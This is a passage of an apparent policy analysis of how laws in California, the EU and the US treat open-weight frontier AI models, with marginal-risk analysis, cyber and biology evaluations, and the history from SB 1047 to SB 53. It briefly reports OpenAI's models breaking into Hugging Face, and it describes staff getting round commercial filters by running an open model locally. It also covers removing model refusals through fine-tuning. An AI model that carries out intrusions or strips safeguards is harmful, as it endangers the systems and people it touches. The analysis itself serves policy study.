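American legislators have mostly chosen not to distinguish between open and closed models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights meets that definition, so a large open developer must publish a safety framework and a transparency report, just as a large closed developer must. The law doesn't require the shutdown mechanism included in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

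Two details make SB 53 workable for open developers. The framework has to explain how the company protects its unreleased weights, but not those it has released, so publishing weights is not a security failure. A model card can also serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information, and open developers usually publish one anyway.

The law may have a gap when a company first sells access to a model and publishes the weights later. If the published weights are the same as the hosted ones, the model is neither new nor substantially modified, so the company might not owe a second transparency report even though it now has far less control over the model.

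The July text of FRONTIER closes this gap. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report before or at the time of release. Treating the release of weights as a separate safety decision is sensible because a hosted model's record gives little evidence of what people could do with an unrestricted copy.

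Other parts of the July text fit open models less well. A large developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as its model is deployed, plus five years. Deployment of a hosted model ends when the company stops offering it, but it is unclear when deployment of an open model ends, so its developer might have to keep the report forever.

For the largest developers, the bill's outside verifiers could create a stronger bias against open release. A verifier that approves an unsafe model can keep its licence only if it had recommended an adequate correction. After release, it can still usefully recommend corrections for a hosted model but not for downloaded copies, so it has good reason to be much stricter before approving an open release.

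Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill covers open-source releases more explicitly. Its text on congress.wiki defines deployment to include releasing an open-source system, so a developer could not avoid the bill's testing programme by giving its model away.

The two newest proposals would probably affect open developers most. An open developer can comply with MONITOR's licensing and SAFE's government tests, because both come before publication. But an official can later withdraw approval of a hosted model, while approval of an open release is final. A cautious official might therefore approve a hosted model but refuse an open release, and these case-by-case licensing decisions could add up to a ban on open frontier models.

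The SAFE announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office doesn't mention open weights. In it, Celeste Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and an open developer can do that. The bill's emergency authority to stop a dangerous model would be less effective after an open release, because the government could order the developer and the hosting platforms to stop distributing the model but could not easily find the people running copies at home.

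### Exemptions in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is more lenient with open models unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 waives both duties if the provider uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, since the weights reveal neither.

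Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify for this exemption if its licence allows only research or other non-commercial use. A non-profit that forbade commercial use of its model could therefore have more paperwork than a large company that allowed any use.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a leading open model has the same Article 55 duties as OpenAI. In one sensible adjustment, the Code of Practice requires a developer to protect the weights against theft only until it publishes or securely deletes them. The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to recall a model. The provider of an open model could stop distributing it in Europe and warn its users, but could not retrieve copies that had already been downloaded.

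A company that changes a model enough to pass the EU's one-third limit becomes its provider. For an ordinary model, the company's duties cover only the modification, so it can add to the existing documentation without reconstructing the original developer's work. This gives the duty to a company that knows what it changed and can test the result.

The guidelines also cover models whose developers clearly exclude Europe from their distribution. If another company builds such a model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company counts as the model's provider. European regulators can then hold that company to a provider's duties, although it may know little about how the original developer trained the model.

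*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that open-source AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed systems, except for a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. This avoids exempting large companies just because they use an open licence. But the safe harbour would be hard to apply to published weights, because a criminal could download a model that a university released purely for research.

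### Matching duties to knowledge and control

Derek Slater's article on openness and safety offers a way to choose between these approaches. He argues that a duty should reflect what a person or company knows and controls. He objects to making open developers monitor and control everything others do with their work, but he doesn't think they should be exempt from regulation.

His main example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to tell apps the user's age range. Apple and Microsoft can add this to their existing accounts, but many versions of Linux, the free operating system, come from non-profits or volunteers who have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible if they had only contributed code to part of a system.

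After open-source organisations objected, legislators wrote a revision that covers complete consumer applications and operating systems but not their components. The revision also exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

Slater presents this as a success, and for volunteers it is. But the exclusion depends on the licence, which is a poor guide to how much control a developer has. A large company could run accounts for millions of users and still distribute its system under an open licence. The revision also works partly because companies with accounts can still provide the age signal for most users, and because a missing signal does limited damage. Both conditions may fail for a frontier model that can help someone build a weapon.

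The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, follows Slater's principle more closely. It largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet limited reporting duties, but does not face the act's fines. An AI law could place similar duties on a non-profit such as EleutherAI, which could write a short safety policy and report the incidents it learned of.

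The principle that duties depend on knowledge and control needs two changes when applied to frontier models. First, the law should count what a developer could have found out with reasonable effort as well as what it actually knew. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its duties by testing less. Second, the law should count the control a developer had before release. If only control after release counted, an open developer would have almost no duties left. The developer had complete control when it decided to publish, so the law can fairly hold it responsible for how it made that decision.

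Even with those changes, there may be no one with a duty to act when action is most needed. In the hospital case, neither the developer nor the platform can reach the attacker's copy, the stranger who removed the model's refusals is anonymous, and the attacker won't obey the law. No law-abiding person can stop the attack unless the startup that turned the copy into a hacking tool notices and cuts off its customer.

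Legislators can narrow this gap by giving platforms duties over what they host, as California has done for AI-generated media. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to mark what those systems produce. Under a 2025 amendment, from January 2027 hosting platforms may not knowingly offer systems that don't mark their output. Limiting the ban to knowing violations spares platforms from inspecting every upload, but it also gives them a reason not to inspect any. A similar rule for dangerous models should therefore require checks on at least the most popular ones.

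Some companies argued that the Transparency Act conflicts with open-source licences. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, disputes this in a template letter to state senators. It argues that none of those companies releases a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence, and that licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) already allow for such laws. Under the GPL, a distributor who can't obey both the licence and the law may not distribute the software at all. An open licence therefore doesn't excuse a developer from a safety duty, but a duty that nobody can perform would stop distribution, as open developers fear.

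No duty on developers or platforms can affect a dangerous copy of a model that is already on an attacker's computer. Mishcon de Reya proposes building systems that stay secure even when attackers have capable AI. A hospital can do this by fixing its software and backing up its records, and the government could help pay. This works better against hacking than against biological weapons, because a hospital can install a software update overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

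## Whether open release raises or lowers the risk

A hospital can use a capable model to look for weak points in its systems, and an attacker can use the same model to look for them too. Publishing a model's weights therefore helps both, and people disagree about who gains more. In July 2026 most large American technology companies publicly defended open release, and Anthropic disputed part of their case.

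### Two events on one day

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the 27th, which alarmed Washington because the model was so good. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 ranked fourth on one index of general ability. Moonshot itself placed K3 slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Policymakers raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The options included sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

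On the same day, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's models, though it did not yet know whose models they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had already caught the intrusion. Staff then tried to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

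Five days later, OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility and confirmed that Hugging Face had begun using open models to contain and reconstruct the attack before the two companies spoke.

The popular story is therefore accurate, but it is weaker evidence for open weights than it seems. The obstacle was a filter that could not distinguish defenders from attackers, and a closed developer can fix that by giving vetted security teams wider access. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme of this kind. A model that runs on the defender's own computers still has the advantage of keeping the stolen credentials in-house, which vetted access would not have done. Even so, Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

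The attack is also hard to use as evidence. The models that carried it out were closed, so keeping weights private did not prevent it. But OpenAI could afterwards deactivate and encrypt the research model that did most of the damage, which would have been impossible with a published model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

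### The letter and the reply

On 24 July, technology companies responded to the talk of a crackdown with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison counted 235 signatories. The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expected the resulting competition to spread the gains and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They also argued that attackers would use advanced AI anyway, so defenders needed models of comparable ability. Finally, they said that outsiders could examine an open model, find its faults and help repair them, whereas a closed model might fail in ways that nobody outside the company could detect.

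The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control over released copies. They concluded that policymakers should avoid premature restrictions on open models and should help startups and researchers get computing power.

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply three days later. Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and partly about competition.

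He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and was especially worried about biology. Besides the mandatory testing described in the previous section, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The signatories defended distillation as an ordinary technique but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

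Neither side asked for a ban, and their main practical difference was over timing. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted developers to test for dangers before release.

### What each side stands to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's business is a fair guide to its position on open weights. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, so it profits when more people run them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which also signed, fund startups that want cheaper models.

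Anthropic keeps its models private and sells access to them, and in July it was preparing to go public. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal. Mandatory testing could also help Anthropic, because if an open model failed, some people who had planned to use it would pay for a hosted one instead.

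Google and OpenAI fit this pattern less well. Both sell mostly closed models, and both signed the letter after first staying out. Signing required little of them, though, since it doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims against evidence.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for analysing it, which researchers should repeat for each kind of misuse:

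1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also warned that the steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model, because they don't weigh the benefits against the risk or cover unforeseen dangers.

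How much risk an open release adds depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose a criminal group succeeds in 10% of its attacks with ordinary tools, 14% with the best existing open model and 15% with a new one. The new model adds five percentage points over ordinary tools, but only one over the existing model. If ten companies in turn each publish a model that adds one point, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, although together they have added ten points. Comparing each new model with those already released also lets the least careful developer set the baseline for everyone else.

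### A cyberattack

In the hospital case, the threat is a criminal group that wants to find and exploit an unknown flaw in the hospital's software. Such groups already have automated tools for finding flaws. Software makers pay outsiders to report flaws, and well-run organisations have several layers of defence so that one flaw does not expose everything.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk here. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had used one to find flaws automatically. But they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

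Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, measured part of this in July 2026, before Moonshot published K3's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two tests. The first measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

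| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the Chrome flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the Chrome test, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

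K3 therefore gave attackers some capability beyond what GLM-5.2 already offered, but it remained far behind the best closed models. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of the risk to a well-defended company. They are more relevant to a small hospital with old software.

The gap of four to seven months between open and closed models gives defenders time. It had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Suppose a software maker finds a flaw with a closed model, and an open model becomes able to find the same flaw five months later. A hospital that installs the fix within three months is protected by then, but one that takes nine months is exposed for four months.

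The gap may already be smaller. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, then published the weights.

The following months roughly tested what happens when attackers can download such a model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) re-examined his earlier prediction that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, had leaked. He wrote after "Black October", when researchers and companies disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws in widely used software. He largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

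These disclosures are hard to interpret because a disclosed flaw is one that somebody reported, and often fixed, so a surge can mean that defenders are catching up. Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The flaw is serious, but an attacker would still have to bring victims to the site. Nobody seems to have counted how many successful attacks used open models, closed models or neither, and without that count neither side can show that it was right about cyberattacks.

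### A biological weapon

A small group with some scientific training that wanted to make a dangerous virus could already find much of the relevant information in public sources. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding it. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. Both studies are more than two years old, though, and tested models much weaker than today's.

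Biology differs most from hacking at the fifth step, the ease of defence. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even at the pace of the American Covid vaccine programme. A few months' warning would then help much less. If a country needed two years to develop and distribute a vaccine, a five-month lead would leave it exposed for 19 months. There is also no reason to assume that the gap measured for hacking is the same for biology.

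A pandemic can also do much more harm than a cyberattack. Raising the chance of a $20 million cyberattack on a hospital by one percentage point adds $200,000 of expected harm. Raising the chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by a thousandth of a percentage point adds $10 million. An increase in risk that seems negligible for hacking could therefore be a good reason not to publish a model that helps with biological viruses.

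Researchers measure marginal risk most directly with human uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. But according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), methods for evaluating misuse are immature and often opaque. Small trials can also miss large effects. Suppose two of 20 people succeed at a laboratory task without a model, and six of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled, but a gap at least that wide would appear about 24% of the time even if the model made no difference. The result is not statistically significant, and a careless reader might conclude that the model is safe. No trial of practical size could detect a change of a thousandth of a percentage point.

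### Making an open model safer before release

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of such requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe Beam as released, before any user retrains it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing protections against such retraining usually fail within a few hundred training steps.

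O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. They used a keyword search to find documents that might concern biological threats, and in one version they ran some of these through a small classifier so that harmless science could stay in. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on all of it, and tested them with questions meant as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge.

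The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed as well as before on unrelated ones. They also resisted retraining on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing protections could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so an attacker with more money could have continued. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with a question, for instance through a search tool. None of the protections the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

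Filtering gives a developer one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vetted vaccine laboratory that needed the filtered-out knowledge would need a second model, which is very expensive to train at the frontier. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method. They added a small removable module to the network for each dangerous subject. When the model trained on virology, for example, most of the learning took place in the virology module, and the researchers often froze the general weights. Deleting the module then removed most of the virology knowledge.

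In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. This single training run gave results close to those of five models trained separately on filtered data. The removed knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining as knowledge that had been filtered out. The removal also worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the larger ones retained more knowledge of the deleted subjects in absolute terms.

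A developer could use this method to host the full model for vetted customers and publish a version without the dangerous modules. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a frontier model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* cautions that the experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. It adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to remove.

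That problem is probably worse for hacking than for virology, because repairing software requires knowledge of how it fails. Even a clean removal of attack knowledge would have made GLM-5.2 much less useful to Hugging Face, which used it because it would work with attack commands. Most users lose little when virology is removed from an open model, so these methods look more promising for biology.

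*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, mentioned in the previous section. To measure the danger, OpenAI trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Both were less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. The release may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available in open models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

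OpenAI therefore checked both how dangerous the model was in absolute terms and how much danger it added beyond existing open models. Using both measures is a sensible answer to the problem of ten releases that each add a little risk, because the absolute limit doesn't change when a rival releases a more dangerous model.

### What a test before release can settle

Most of the claims in the July dispute are empirical, but a test before release can settle only some of them.

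| Claim | Evidence needed | Can a test before release settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights widen access and competition | Prices, usage and new companies | No |
| Outsiders find and repair faults | Faults reported after release, and how many users install the repair | No |
| Defenders gain more than attackers | Successful attacks, and how fast defenders respond | Only what the model can do for each |
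| A model gives dangerous help with biology | Trials with and without the model | Yes, if the effect is large |
| Safeguards survive tampering | Attempts to remove them | Only for the methods tried |
| Spreading power is worth some added risk | Largely a value judgment | No |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes less than three weeks of tests on several versions of a closed OpenAI model, including one without biological safeguards. An early version, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. This fix was useful for a hosted model, but users of an open model could undo it. The decision to release a model openly should therefore depend mainly on whether its abilities without safeguards are acceptable.

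Even a good test measures only what a model can do when it is tested. Users may later find better ways to train it or connect it to more powerful tools, so the developer of an open model needs a margin of safety. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the prominent open developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI advise setting the test thresholds for extra caution more conservatively for open models than for closed ones.

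Somebody also has to decide in advance which test results would block a release and whose models the rule covers. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global, and include China, to work. The British and American institutes could test K3 early because Moonshot hosted it before publishing the weights, but they had no power to delay the release. An American law could hold back Reflection's next model while a similar Chinese one remained available for download. Reflection could then argue, correctly, that its model would add very little risk, and legislators would have to decide whether to judge a model by the risk it adds or by what it can do.

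## What opposition removed between two California bills

California's legislators have considered most of these objections twice. In August 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Comparing the two texts shows which duties opponents removed, and the opponents' letters help explain why.

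### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little supervision. A developer would have had these duties:

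- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards.
- Every year from 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor.
- After a safety incident, it had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

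SB 1047's most demanding provision would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. A court could have decided that a company had accepted too much risk, whereas under SB 53 the company itself decides how much to accept.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a $100 million training run, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation hurt someone, damaged or stole property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped a test with none of these results might have faced a court order, but not this fine. SB 53 has much smaller penalties, but the state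 can seek them even if a violation hasn't caused harm.

### How the bill changed during 2024

The California Legislature's April text had no cost threshold, and its exemption made little sense. A developer could escape most of the duties by certifying, before training a model, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. It also claimed that this would stop companies from training frontier models, but that was an exaggeration, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it took the required precautions.

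In response to criticism, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter in June by removing the exemption. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024) explains that every developer of a covered model would then have to assess the model's risks. The committee also made voluntary audits compulsory from 2028, and the final text brought that date forward to 2026. Most other changes favoured developers.

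| | April 2024 | June and July 2024 | August 2024, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or similarly capable | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Fine-tuned models covered | Mostly exempt | From 3 × 10^25 operations | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if above $10 million |
| Safety standard | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
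| Certification under penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shutdown duty | Wording unclear | Wording unclear | Only copies the developer controls |

The change in the safety standard was a large concession. A developer can rarely rule out the possibility of a disaster, but it can take reasonable care, which negligence law also expects. A developer that took such care would meet the standard even if its model still caused a disaster.

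### What the opponents wrote

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) set out one of the fullest cases against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Besides its usual argument about compliance costs, the firm wrote that auditors had no agreed measures of AI safety. It predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the lists useless. It also argued that American law normally regulates technology when it reaches consumers and leaves companies free to research and develop it before then.

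Y Combinator organised a letter from startups claiming that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, wrote that developers would bear some responsibility for whatever others built from their models. It later called for a veto, arguing that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones.

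Some academics had similar worries. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called the proposal "troubling" and feared that it would concentrate the technology in a few big companies. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) notes that her institute receives funding from companies including Google and IBM. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill.

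Wiener answered that the bill covered only the largest developers, and that the leading laboratories had already promised the White House they would take safety measures. He wanted to make such promises enforceable. The Assembly committee added that the required risk assessments broadly matched what these companies already claimed to do. The duties would therefore have added little burden unless those claims were false, in which case the bill was more necessary than the companies admitted.

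Large companies opposed the bill too. Transformer found that no big technology company publicly supported it. Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and Meta expressed concerns. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the opponents. Anthropic was more favourable by August, calling the amended bill "substantially improved" and saying its benefits probably outweighed its costs, according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*. This opposition makes it hard to believe that the industry's leaders wanted the bill as protection from startups. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI, so they were not speaking only for small companies.

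### Did it reach startups?

The bill imposed duties on developers, meaning people who trained a model above the thresholds or fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Its text doesn't support Andreessen Horowitz's claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The hypothetical medical startup from the discussion of thresholds, which fine-tuned an open model with 10^24 operations, would have been far below the fine-tuning threshold.

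The firm also warned that at least three existing models (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4) exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee estimated in June that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that.

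Andreessen Horowitz was right that a startup with rich investors could be covered, because SB 1047 had no revenue test, and that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The August amendment added a minimum of $10 million. This made little immediate difference, because fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would already have cost about $21 million, based on Heim and Koessler's estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024.

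The firm predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. For new models, the $100 million minimum made this less likely, because that sum bought more computation every year. If prices fell by 30% a year, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in mid-2024 without reaching the minimum, and about 3.4 × 10^26 by the end of 2026. Over time, the bill would have become easier on startups and more likely to miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

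### Could developers go to jail?

Wiener called the claim about jail "categorically false", and he was right about the claim as Y Combinator's signatories worded it. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so a developer that made an honest mistake about misuse would not have committed it. Andreessen Horowitz accepted in its letter that perjury requires wilful conduct.

But until August, the bill did include a criminal penalty. It would have required an executive to certify, under penalty of perjury, how much harm a model might reasonably cause and whether the company's precautions might fail. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, pointed out that perjury suits statements about the past better than forecasts about a general-purpose technology. A prosecutor would have struggled to prove that an executive didn't believe a forecast, but an executive might not have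 wanted to rely on that. The final bill required only a signed statement of compliance, not one made under penalty of perjury.

### Did the shutdown rule cover other people's copies?

Both sides had a case about the shutdown rule until August, because legislators had drafted it badly. The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies on computers in the control "of a person", without specifying which person. In June the committee changed the definition to stopping "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer".

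Andreessen Horowitz interpreted the June wording to mean that a developer had to be able to shut down every covered model, even one held by someone else. The committee had written that the rule applied only to models a developer controlled. The definitions support the committee's reading, since an unmodified copy counted as a derivative and the rule excluded derivatives the developer didn't control. Still, a company facing large penalties could reasonably want this stated plainly. In August legislators settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer" to the part about covered models as well.

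Open-weight developers had a better objection, which the amendments only partly addressed. SB 1047 would also have required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not cause critical harm. In the June version of the bill, this duty covered even models that someone else had fine-tuned using nearly a third as much computation as the original training. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee this. It cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion.

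The August text was poorly drafted and may have narrowed this duty by accident. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, though a criminal can remove a model's safeguards for far less. The developer would still have had to consider such changes when it tested the original model.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's (2024) reasons for rejecting the bill differed from the startups' objections. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence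 about how AI was developing.

Startups wanted a law that reached fewer companies, but Newsom's first reason for the veto supports one that reaches more. Newsom also agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, quotes the senator's complaint that the governor thought the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that Newsom had not offered this advice while legislators could still use it.

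SB 53 does little to address Newsom's first two objections. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test for the main duties, which do not depend on how people use the model. It addresses the third objection better by requiring companies to disclose information that the state can learn from.

### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They took no position on any bill, but argued that legislators should not wait for observed harm, and that modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries also count as evidence. They recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting.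 They considered thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and said officials should be able to adapt them.

Wiener built SB 53 on these recommendations. In July 2025 an Assembly committee proposed adding yearly audits, starting in 2030, to carry out the advice on outside evaluation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the late start was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The committee also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled, but they would not have to build that ability.

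Neither proposal survived. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists what legislators cut "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered. They also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

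| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10^26 operations, with a minimum cost | 10^26 operations, with a revenue test for fuller duties | Kept in altered form |
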